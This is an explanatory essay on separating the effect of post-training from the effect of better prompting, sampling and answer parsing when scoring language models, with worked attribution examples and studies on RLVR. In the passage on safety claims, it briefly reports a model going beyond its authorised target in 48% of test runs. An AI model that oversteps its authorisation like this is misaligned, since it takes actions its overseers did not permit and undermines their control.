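# Elicitation-optimised baselines: separating the effect of training from the effect of better prompting

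## What is compared when a model is said to have improved

An elicitation-optimised baseline is a language model's score before a given round of training, measured with the best prompt, sampling settings and scoring rules that a deliberate search could find. Researchers need it to isolate the effect of the training. They usually score the model before and after training and credit the training with the difference, but that difference also includes any improvement in how they prompted the model and scored its answers. If they ran the first test badly and the second one well, the gain from training will look larger than it was.

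Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller collection of requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question when before it might have added a similar one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and the developers update the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

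Post-training includes all training after pretraining, and a claim of improvement can concern any stage of it. The starting model is the model before the training under test, whether a base model or one already tuned to follow instructions, and the trained model is the model after that training.

### How a question becomes a point

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Each question is put to the model in a prompt, which also contains instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. A program then draws the reply token by token from the model's probabilities, under sampling settings such as the amount of randomness and the maximum length. The readout is the method that turns the output into a score, such as a parser that searches the text for a final answer, a second model acting as judge, or a vote over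 several samples. The prompt, sampling settings and readout together make up the evaluation settings.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) describe these choices for a multiple-choice benchmark in 91 languages. Their prompt lets the model reason freely but requires the chosen letter inside a pair of answer tags. At first, a reply without a well-formed tag scored zero. After looking at the models' replies, they added a lenient readout that also accepts a letter with further text inside the tag, a bare letter, or a sentence that states the answer outright. They could instead have compared the probabilities that the model gives to each option, but that older readout is unavailable for several commercial models, and tokenisation and answer length can bias it.

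They also concede that a required format may mix knowledge of the subject with the instruction-following that models acquire in post-training, but argue that a model usually has to follow a format to be of practical use. That defence is reasonable for ranking finished products, but the mixing causes trouble in a before-and-after comparison, because instruction-following may be exactly what the training changed.

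Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, without changing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a Python interpreter, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Some evaluators also count light fine-tuning as elicitation, but a comparison meant to isolate the effect of training needs the narrower definition.

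A default baseline is the starting model's score under settings that nobody has searched over. A tuned baseline is its score under the best settings found in a stated search. A frozen baseline is a tuned baseline whose settings and analysis plan the researchers fixed before training began, so that they could not adjust either after seeing how the trained model behaves. The training effect is the part of a score difference due to changed weights when the evaluation settings follow a stated rule. The elicitation effect is the part due to changed settings when the weights are fixed.

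### A correct answer marked wrong

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, provided a clear example of an elicitation effect. Its maths test gave each model 1,324 difficult problems, showed it five solved examples, and required it to end its reply with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct". A reply that ended "So it's 1/9" earned nothing, even if it was right, because the parser found no answer to compare. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the maintainers replaced the parser and re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points, with no change to its weights. Scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled, because those models typically put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old parser could not extract. The new parser also handled sets,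 matrices and rounded decimals better, so the missing phrase was only part of the problem.

Suppose a laboratory trains one of these models under the old parser. Before training, the model solves 50 problems in 100 but puts only 30 of its solutions in the format the parser accepts. Training rewards replies that the parser accepts, and afterwards the model solves the same 50 problems and formats all the solutions correctly. Its score rises from 30 to 50, but it has not become better at mathematics, and a more tolerant parser would have added the same 20 points without training. The training did cause the rise in one sense, because it changed the weights and therefore the replies, which are now more useful to anyone who needs machine-readable answers.

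A strict readout can also hide a gain or make it look like a loss. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a leaderboard user, ChuckMcSneed, pointed out that this instruction-tuned model had scored much lower in maths than its base model. The maintainers replied that a mathematically correct answer did not count unless it matched the expected format. The base model, trained only to continue text, presumably copied the closing phrase of the examples more readily than the instruction-tuned model, which had already been trained to answer in a different style. Anyone who took the two scores at face value would have concluded that post-training had made the model worse at maths.

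The effect has not faded with stronger models. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, a model plays over many turns, and a program called the harness determines how much of the model's earlier moves and reasoning appears in each new prompt. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness kept the earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off.

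OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has since measured a comparable gap itself. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 62.7% under a standard harness and 99.9% under one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. It also admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With both models on the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement but a good deal smaller than the one in the headlines.

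### Why the starting model tends to get the poorer test

Much of the damage from errors of this kind would cancel if they affected both models equally, but the way people develop training methods makes that unlikely. A project goes through many runs, and between them the researchers rewrite the prompt, fix the parser when it rejects good answers, raise the length limit and adjust the reward. In RLVR, the checker that assigns rewards is also a readout, often much the same as the one used for the final score, so training pushes the model directly towards output that this readout accepts. The starting model often gets only a single evaluation with whatever settings were at hand, or a score copied from another paper, so the gap can widen without anyone cheating.

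Scoring the starting model again under the project's final settings removes only some of the imbalance, because those settings were developed around the trained model and may not suit the starting model, particularly if it is a base model. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes a base model that continued a question with the wrong option, "C", followed by a teacher's explanation of why C is wrong. A parser that takes the first letter records a mistake and discards the explanation. Pretraining optimises a model to produce plausible text, which can include a wrong answer followed by a correction.

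Comparing against a default baseline can make it hard to choose between training methods. Two methods may each report a gain of ten points, one by improving the model's reasoning and the other by teaching it to finish within the length limit, and a reader cannot tell from the scores alone which is which. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, notes that improvements in capability increasingly centre on post-training. A growing share of claimed progress therefore depends on such comparisons. A default baseline can also lead developers to waste compute on training when better prompting would have been enough. The AI Security Institute refers to research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. That range is too wide to settle any particular case, but it justifies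 trying a prompt search before paying for a training run. Training may still be the better choice, since a long prompt or a vote over many samples uses extra compute every time.

Safety claims rest on the same subtraction. When a dangerous ability appears only after training, and the baseline was a default one, the training looks like the cause, even though a better prompt might have drawn the ability out of the starting model. When training is meant to make a model safer, a change in instructions, tools or safeguards can be mistaken for a change in the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test where Astra did so 0% of the time. This compares two successive models rather than one model before and after a single intervention. Even so, crediting training with the drop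 requires knowing whether both models worked under the same prompts and safeguards, and how hard anyone tried to make each of them overstep.

### Under-tuned baselines in earlier machine learning

Researchers ran into this problem well before they were comparing prompts. At that time, the neglected settings were hyperparameters, the choices that govern a training run, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared three designs of recurrent network, a common type of language model at the time. The LSTM dates from 1997. The other two, the newer Recurrent Highway Network and a design found by automated search, had better published results. The researchers tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts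 the next word, on a standard corpus called the Penn Treebank.

The best published figures were 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for the automatically found design. The tuned LSTM reached 58.3 with less than half as many parameters as the automatically found design. Tuning improved the highway network too, but only to 62.2. Melis and his co-authors thought it likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more heavily than anyone had tuned the LSTM. They call such uneven tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development". They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs, and on a third, character-level dataset their results fell slightly short of the best published ones, probably because they trained for less time. The tuning also took a lot of compute, since one search involved about 1,500 separate training runs. Tuning the evaluation of an existing model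 requires no retraining, so a default baseline is harder to excuse there.

A year later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) cited this result in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* as an example of a wider failure to identify where empirical gains come from. They mention similar findings in reinforcement learning and image generation. They suggest that authors may emphasise a new architecture when the improvement came from tuning, because reviewers prize technical novelty. A common safeguard is the ablation study, in which researchers remove one change at a time and measure how the score changes, though Lipton and Steinhardt consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

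Surveys give some idea of how often baselines are understated. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 73% of the articles it examined discussed tuning the proposed model, while 78% gave no information about tuning the baselines. The reviewers acknowledge that some baselines may have been tuned without this being reported. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), as summarised in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), provide stronger evidence. Of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved partial differential equations faster than numerical methods did, 60 understated what the numerical methods could do. The same overview mentions a re-examination of seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the under-reported baselines were the starting models' scores.

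Pretraining optimisers are a recent, well-measured example. An optimiser is the rule that turns each error signal into a change of weights, and AdamW has long been the default. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined alternatives whose inventors had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. They first tuned only the learning rate in a training recipe that several of those inventors had used for their AdamW baseline, which made AdamW up to twice as fast. When they tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times.

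Giving every optimiser identical settings would not have been fair either. The optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, recommends comparable tuning budgets and cautions that using AdamW's hyperparameters for a new method may put it at an unfair disadvantage. The same problem arises with prompts, because wording that works well for a trained model may work badly for its starting model.

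Some gains remain even against a strong baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) used the same baseline setting to test a method that holds the size of the weight matrices constant during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon had earlier had an advantage of only about 10% over AdamW, the modified Muon was 20 to 30% faster.

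## How to divide a gain between training and better elicitation

Let S(w, e) be the score of a model with weights w under evaluation settings e. The weights are w₀ before training and w₁ afterwards. The settings are e₀ by default and e₁ once someone has tuned them. A project that compares its trained model under tuned settings with a default baseline reports the gain

S(w₁, e₁) − S(w₀, e₀).

Separating the effect of the weights from the effect of the settings requires two more measurements: the starting model with the tuned settings, and the trained model with the default settings. The invented example below includes all four measurements and uses the same tuned prompt for both models.

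| | Default settings (e₀) | Tuned settings (e₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (w₀) | 40 | 58 |
| Trained model (w₁) | 60 | 66 |

### Two exact splits that disagree

The reported gain is 66 − 40 = 26 points. Suppose we change the settings first. The starting model goes from 40 to 58, and training then takes the score from 58 to 66, so elicitation gets 18 points and training 8. If we change the weights first, training takes the score from 40 to 60 and the better settings add the last 6, so training gets 20. In symbols, the gain equals

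[S(w₀, e₁) − S(w₀, e₀)] + [S(w₁, e₁) − S(w₀, e₁)] = 18 + 8

and it also equals

[S(w₁, e₀) − S(w₀, e₀)] + [S(w₁, e₁) − S(w₁, e₀)] = 20 + 6.

Whether to count training or elicitation first is an accounting choice. It doesn't depend on the order in which the laboratory did the work, since anyone who kept both sets of weights can measure all four scores afterwards. Forecasters face the same problem when they explain why two runs of a model differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that replacing the inputs in any order accounts for the whole gap, but that the order can materially change each input's share.

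The two splits disagree because of the interaction, which is

S(w₁, e₁) − S(w₁, e₀) − S(w₀, e₁) + S(w₀, e₀) = 66 − 60 − 58 + 40 = −12.

If training and the tuned prompt had helped independently, their separate gains of 20 and 18 would have lifted the score to 78. The actual score was 66, 12 points lower, because the two gains partly overlapped. Suppose the test has 100 questions, neither change makes the model miss a question it used to get right, and no question needs both changes. The prompt alone fixes 18 wrong answers and training alone fixes 20, but together they fix only 26, so either one alone would have fixed 12 of them. Perhaps the tuned prompt tells the model to work step by step and box its answer, and training taught it to do so unasked. A negative interaction like this means that training taught the model what the prompt would have supplied. The interaction can also be positive,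 for instance when training teaches a model to use a calculator that only the tuned settings provide.

A negative interaction can also arise because scores cannot exceed 100%. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised the chemical validity of a model's output from 15.7% to 72.1% with basic prompts and from 50.3% to 97.4% with optimised ones, an interaction of −9.3 points. Some of that is probably overlap, but a model that starts at 50.3% cannot gain more than 49.7 points. In odds (valid answers per invalid one), training multiplied the result by about 14 with basic prompts and about 37 with optimised ones, so the interaction is positive. In the invented example, training multiplies the odds by 2.25 under the default settings and by only 1.4 under the tuned ones, so the overlap still appears when measured in odds.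 Comparing which questions each change corrected is a more direct check than either calculation.

### What averaging the two orders gives

A researcher who does not want to choose an order can average the results of both. The average is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. It assigns (8 + 20) / 2 = 14 points to training and (18 + 6) / 2 = 12 to elicitation. This is the same as crediting each with the points that only it could deliver, 8 for training and 6 for elicitation, and splitting the 12 overlapping points equally. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) describes the same rule for any number of factors, with each interaction shared equally among the factors involved.

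The case for this method is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once (*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, 2019): the shares add up to the total, interchangeable factors receive equal shares, a factor that never changes the result receives nothing, and when two scores are added together, each factor's share of the sum equals its shares of the two scores added together. The method can also separate the prompt from the parser, but every extra factor doubles the number of scores to measure. A trial analysis in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) needed 128 combinations for seven factors.

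Few people, however, need the average of 14 points. A developer who already has the tuned prompt gains 8 points from training, and one who will never use it gains 20. The average also keeps half of the error that a poor default baseline introduces. Suppose the parser had missed more of the starting model's answers, so that its default score was 30 and the other three scores stayed the same. Training's share would rise from 14 to 19 even though the training had done nothing more, while the difference under the tuned settings would still be 8. Publishing all four scores with their intervals is better than publishing a split. The interaction is the least certain figure because it includes the sampling error of all four scores.

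### Which comparison supports which claim

The starting and trained models can be compared in several legitimate ways, and the choice depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Difference to measure |
|---|---|
| What did the change of weights do under these particular settings? | S(w₁, e) − S(w₀, e), with the same e for both |
| How much more can the model do when each version has its ideal prompt? | The highest S(w₁, e) over all settings, minus the highest S(w₀, e) |
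| How much more can people get out of it for the same tuning effort? | The best score found for w₁ minus the best found for w₀, after equal searches |
| What will users notice? | The trained model as delivered, minus the starting model with the default they had |

When both models are tested with the same settings, only the weights differ, so the 20-point rise under the default settings is a real effect of training. It is not necessarily a rise in what the model can do, because much of it may be formatting, as in the earlier case of a model that solved the same 50 problems before and after training. Shared settings can also favour one of the models, since the best prompt often differs before and after training.

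When both models share a prompt, the measured gain depends on which model the prompt was tuned on. Suppose the tuned prompt in the example, A, is the best one for the starting model, and a separate search finds a prompt B with which the trained model scores 69 instead of 66 but the starting model scores only 50. The gain is 66 − 58 = 8 with A for both models, 69 − 50 = 19 with B for both, and 69 − 58 = 11 with each model's best prompt. Sampling error aside, the last figure always lies between the other two, because the trained model can do no better with A than with B, and the starting model no better with B than with A. A project usually ends with a prompt tuned on the trained model, and using that prompt for both models tends to overstate the gain in best performance. Using a prompt tuned on the starting model for both tends to understate it.

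Nobody can try every prompt, so "each model at its own best" means each model with the best prompt found. If a team tries 200 prompts on the trained model and five on the starting model, the comparison still favours the trained model. An equal search budget corrects this, but a small budget can still understate the ability of a model that is hard to prompt. Ten attempts may be plenty for a model that follows instructions but far too few for a base model, which may need well-chosen worked examples before it gives an answer that a parser can read. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison with larger budgets for both models. If the gap keeps shrinking, the first estimate of the gain from training was too high.

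The right summary score depends on how the model will be used. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends the highest score across prompts for developers who will build one fixed prompt into one application, and the average over many prompts for those presenting a new model for general use. Training could make a model less sensitive to wording, which would raise the average without changing the highest score. This would help people who write their own prompts, but not a developer with one carefully tuned prompt.

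Comparing against the user's default measures the change in the product, so it can properly mix causes. If a company releases the trained model together with the tuned prompt, its customers go from 40 to 66, and 26 points is the improvement they will notice. The company would be wrong to attribute all 26 points to training. The opposite mistake is to compare the trained model at default settings with a tuned baseline. That gives 60 − 58 = 2 points, which understates the effect of training because only the starting model was given a tuned prompt.

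The comparison at equal search budgets best supports the claim that training improved the model, because it excludes gains that better prompting could have produced without training. In the example, that leaves a gain of 8 points. If it had left none, the 20-point gain under the default settings would still justify saying that training made the model easier to use, which may be all the customers wanted.

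### Causing a gain and creating an ability

Even the 8 points do not show that the starting model lacked an ability. It might already have solved those extra questions once in every 50 attempts, and training might have made it solve them routinely. People often confuse whether training caused a gain with whether it created a new ability, especially when the training was reinforcement learning.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose separating the two by accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and optimisation. They call training capability elicitation if it makes behaviours inside this set more likely, and capability creation if it changes the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost every sequence of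 tokens some probability above zero, so nearly everything is possible in the strict mathematical sense. Unlike the elicitation effect, their capability elicitation includes changes to the model's weights.

Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting distribution. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. For two possible answers a and b, with rewards R(a) and R(b), the ideal result of such training satisfies

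log [q(a) / q(b)] = log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β,

where p₀ is the probability before training and q the probability afterwards. Suppose that a wrong answer is 500 times as common as the right one, and that the right one earns one more unit of reward. With β = 0.2 the wrong answer is still about three times as common after training. With β = 0.1 the right one is about 44 times as common. The benchmark score would leap, and an observer might well suspect a new ability, although the training only reweighted answers that the model could already give.

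Li and Liu conclude that the name of a training method doesn't show whether it gave a model new abilities or only made existing behaviours more likely. Supervised fine-tuning can add abilities if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning can simply reweight what the model already does. They sort behaviours by how hard they were to produce before training. The model produces some reliably and some only in repeated samples. Others require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so the model produces them only with help such as search, tools or rewards for partial progress. The rest are out of reach until training supplies new information. Li and Liu think a fair test of reinforcement learning would compare it with fine-tuning on correct answers selected by a checker, because ordinary fine-tuning may never include the model's rare successes.

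They also answer the objection that reinforcement learning does create abilities, because a checker can reward strategies that no human demonstrated. They accept that it can contribute to creation, but credit the whole combination of reward, search and feedback. This is a reasonable account of causes, but it exposes a weakness in the distinction between creation and elicitation, because reweighting can itself bring a behaviour within reach. If a solution turns up once in 100,000 attempts and training makes it common, the training counts as creation under their definition, because it changed what the model can practically produce, and as elicitation under their explanation, because it amplified something already there. This conflict arises less often in practice than it might, because training can only reward a success that has been sampled. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the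 Reasoning Boundary* that when a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a typical group of eight attempts contains no correct one in 92% of cases.

### How far accessible support can be measured

Li and Liu report no experiments and concede that accessible support has no unique estimator. It depends on the starting model, the sampling method, the scoring and the compute budget. The usual substitute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a problem the model solves with probability p. In the resulting test, stated in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the starting model's boundary has moved if problems it never solved become solvable with the same large number of samples.

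Whether training counts as having "created" the ability to solve a problem can depend on the cut-off and the number of samples the evaluator chooses. Zhou counts a problem as out of reach if the starting model's pass@256 is 40% or less, which corresponds to solving it less than about once in 500 attempts, and says that such cut-offs "are not fundamental constants". A problem with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a pass@256 of 23%, so it is out of reach. With 1,024 samples the figure is 64%, so the same 40% rule would put the problem within reach.

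Chance can also distort a count of the abilities that training adds. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Before training, they drew 256 answers to each of 976 problems from three held-out benchmarks, and for 265 problems none was correct. After training, 38 of the 265 had at least one correct answer in a fresh 256. But a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a nearly 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the 265 were problems the model could already solve occasionally before training.

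The researchers calculated how easily luck could explain each case. If the success rate had not changed, and the two sets of samples together contained c correct answers, the probability that all of them fell in the later set would be roughly one half to the power c. That is 50% for one correct answer, and 21 of the 38 problems had only one. It is about 3% for five, and only three problems had five or more. The calculation also treats each problem alone, and doesn't account for the researchers having selected the 265 problems because they had no correct answers in the first set. A second set of samples from the untrained model would show directly how many problems go from no correct answers to at least one by luck.

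Losses outnumbered gains. Of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved at least once, the trained model never solved 152, including 32 that the starting model had solved five times or more. Chen and colleagues argue that a falling total can therefore hide real additions. To support this, they trained a version only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. That is better evidence than the 38 cases, though it comes from a single run per method. They also found that accepting any boxed answer helped the starting model on every benchmark, and they interpret part of the early gain from RLVR as better instruction-following.

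The strongest evidence that training can create a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the rules of a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward failed because the model never produced a correct program to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to the strict reward once the model had made some progress. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and finished at 100% on the test puzzles.

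If the 100 test puzzles each received 128 attempts, the starting model failed about 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below roughly one in 4,000. Luck cannot explain a rise from there to 100%, and the failure of ordinary reinforcement learning makes simple amplification unlikely. This fits what Li and Liu say about unlikely intermediate steps, since the partial credit guided the model through them. But the 12,800 failures do not rule out success with a better prompt. A few solved examples or a fuller explanation of the language might have let the untrained model solve some of the test puzzles, and a tuned baseline would have to try them. Every count of unsolved problems made with only one prompt has the same limitation.

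It is also hard to decide what counts as one ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 800 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it completes more than one in five. By the pass@256 test, training has brought the whole solution within reach, yet the model could usually do every step beforehand. I would call this both a new ability to solve the problem and an improvement in old skills, and either description is fine as long as the writer makes clear which one is meant.

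Another approach measures how much a model has to learn before an ability shows. This matters for safety because people with few resources can bring out a latent ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a test without training. During the model's first pass over the training examples, they record its loss before each update, which is how badly it predicts the correct answer, in bits. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples from each recorded loss and add up the differences. If the recorded losses on four examples are 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and the finished model's average loss is 0.5 bits, the model has absorbed 4 bits.

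*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead, and finds that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version.

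These measures don't depend on an arbitrary number of samples, but the number of bits depends on the training algorithm, and learning the answer format adds an early burst that must be separated from learning the task. Donoway and colleagues also define the measure for supervised learning, where every example includes its answer, so it doesn't apply directly to RLVR. For a tuned baseline, the most useful finding is that training on a single example sometimes elicits much of a model's performance. A researcher can try putting one example in the prompt before changing any weights.

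## How prompts and answer scoring can understate what the starting model can do

A model that is able to answer a question can still be marked wrong because of the prompt, the sampling, where its reply ends or how its answer is read out. Post-training often removes these losses because its templates, stopping markers and answer formats are similar to those in the tests.

### The prompt

Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Testing such a model without the template can lower its score by many points. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports that adding the template raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score from 84.5% to 91.0% on an English multiple-choice task, and from 33.5% to 80.5% on a version that used symbols. A base model may have seen little text in that format,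 so the template can lower its score. When the same researchers gave 17 models one plain prompt, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.0% and its post-trained version scored 39.5%. They caution against treating such gaps as effects of post-training.

The layout of worked examples in a prompt can affect a model's score more than the examples themselves. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares two layouts on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B scored about 88% with no examples. With two solved examples written into the question text, it scored between 75% and 78% under three wordings of the prompt and 37% under a fourth. When the same examples appeared as earlier turns of a chat, it scored about 90% under all four wordings. The scores of Falcon3-3B, a model of similar size, stayed within about two points throughout, so the size of the effect was not predictable without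 trying both layouts.

Training can also change how much a model depends on examples. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested base and instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. With eight worked examples, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Without examples, the base version solved 90.8% and the tuned version about 58%. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 4 points when the prompt included examples and about 33 points when it didn't.

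These scores are pass@20, so a question counts as solved if any of 20 replies is right. The comparison is flawed because Munjal and colleagues sampled those replies differently for the two versions. For the base models, they branched on several likely first tokens and then always took the most likely next token, while for the tuned models they used ordinary random sampling. Some of the 33 points may come from that difference, but it can't easily explain why the gap changed so much when the examples were removed.

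Adding examples to the prompt can change whether a fine-tuned model appears better or worse than its starting model. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's score for writing executable solutions to optimisation problems when the prompt had no examples, but the fine-tuned model scored below its starting model when the prompt had five. *OraclePhys* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on structural mechanics. Two of them, which had never produced a ranking in training, scored below the starting model on a test that asked for one. Adding two worked examples to the prompt removed both apparent losses and barely changed the starting model's score. The examples slightly lowered the score of a model that had already learned to rank, because its training prompts had contained no examples.

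Format instructions can lower accuracy even when the scoring ignores format. *The Format Tax* (2026) accepts correct answers in any format. In one set-up, asking Qwen3-32B to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format, lowered its accuracy on a maths benchmark from 84.4% to 78.0%. The loss disappeared when the model could reason first, or when it answered freely and converted the answer to JSON in a second turn. A more tolerant parser cannot recover these points, because the answers themselves were wrong.

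### Sampling and stopping

Temperature controls the randomness of sampling. At temperature T, the sampler picks each token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. RLVR moves probability towards rewarded replies, so a high temperature may well hurt the starting model more than the trained one.

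Greedy decoding may also understate what a model can do. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used it to measure 38.5% on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with a public score of about 85%. They tried three prompt formats on 100 questions and got between 38% and 44% with each, so the prompt probably did not cause the gap. They attributed it to greedy decoding, since the public score comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but they did not test that explanation. A length limit that cuts off long reasoning could produce a similar shortfall.

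A base model often keeps writing after it has answered. Erkan's blog post *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, about a paper of the same name, shows a base model answering a word problem about seashells. The model correctly worked out 16, repeated the question and answered 8, explained why the answer was 16, and then began the question again. Evaluators can prevent this with a stop sequence, a string at which the program cuts the reply. Cutting at the word "Question" would have left only the correct working. But the benchmark also required a particular marker before the final number, so a strict parser would still have given no credit.

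Training can change the length of a model's replies for reasons unrelated to ability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found one reason in GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO divides each reply's contribution to the update by its length, so it penalises each token of a long wrong reply less than each token of a short one, and wrong replies tend to get longer. A length limit that suits one version of a model may therefore cut off replies from the other.

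### Five readouts

| Readout | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed text | The finished reply | The answer that a fixed rule extracts, marked right or wrong |
| Likelihood ranking | The question and each possible answer | The answer to which the model gives the highest probability |
| Probability with a threshold | A probability that the model states, or one computed from its token probabilities | Yes or no, depending on which side of the threshold it falls |
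| Judge model | The question, the reply, grading instructions and usually a reference answer | A verdict or a grade |
| Vote over samples | Answers extracted from several replies to one question | The most common answer |

A parser can reject correct answers because of their formatting. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had to answer GSM8K questions in JSON. It wrapped each answer in the markdown fence used to display code, so the parser rejected all 1,319 replies, including correct ones. A new prompt that forbade the fence raised the score from zero to about 80% on validation questions.

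Parsers can also mark wrong answers as correct, and their errors can affect one model more than the other. Munjal and colleagues scored replies to a harder maths benchmark with a standard grader and with Math-Verify, the parser that Hugging Face adopted for its leaderboard. Under the standard grader, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version. Under Math-Verify the gap was only 0.8 points, because the tuned model's score rose by 6.4 points and the base model's fell by 3.6. For the much larger Kimi-K2, instruction tuning appeared to add 0.4 points under one grader and subtract 0.4 under the other.

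Likelihood ranking needs no parser, but its results depend on how the options are worded. A one-token option with probability 0.2 ranks above a three-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.5, because the three multiply to 0.125. Averaging the log-probabilities per token reverses the ranking. A correct answer with several possible phrasings may also rank below a wrong answer with one obvious phrasing, because the correct answer's probability is divided among its phrasings.

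Ranking removes the formatting but also changes what is measured. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each of 88,910 multiple-choice questions into a set of plain statements, one per option. They tested whether each of 95 models gave the true statement the highest probability, and also prompted the models with the original questions in the usual way. Small models often did better at ranking. As models grew, prompted accuracy rose steeply and overtook ranking accuracy, which improved slowly. Instruction tuning had little effect on ranking accuracy but let prompted accuracy overtake it at smaller model sizes.

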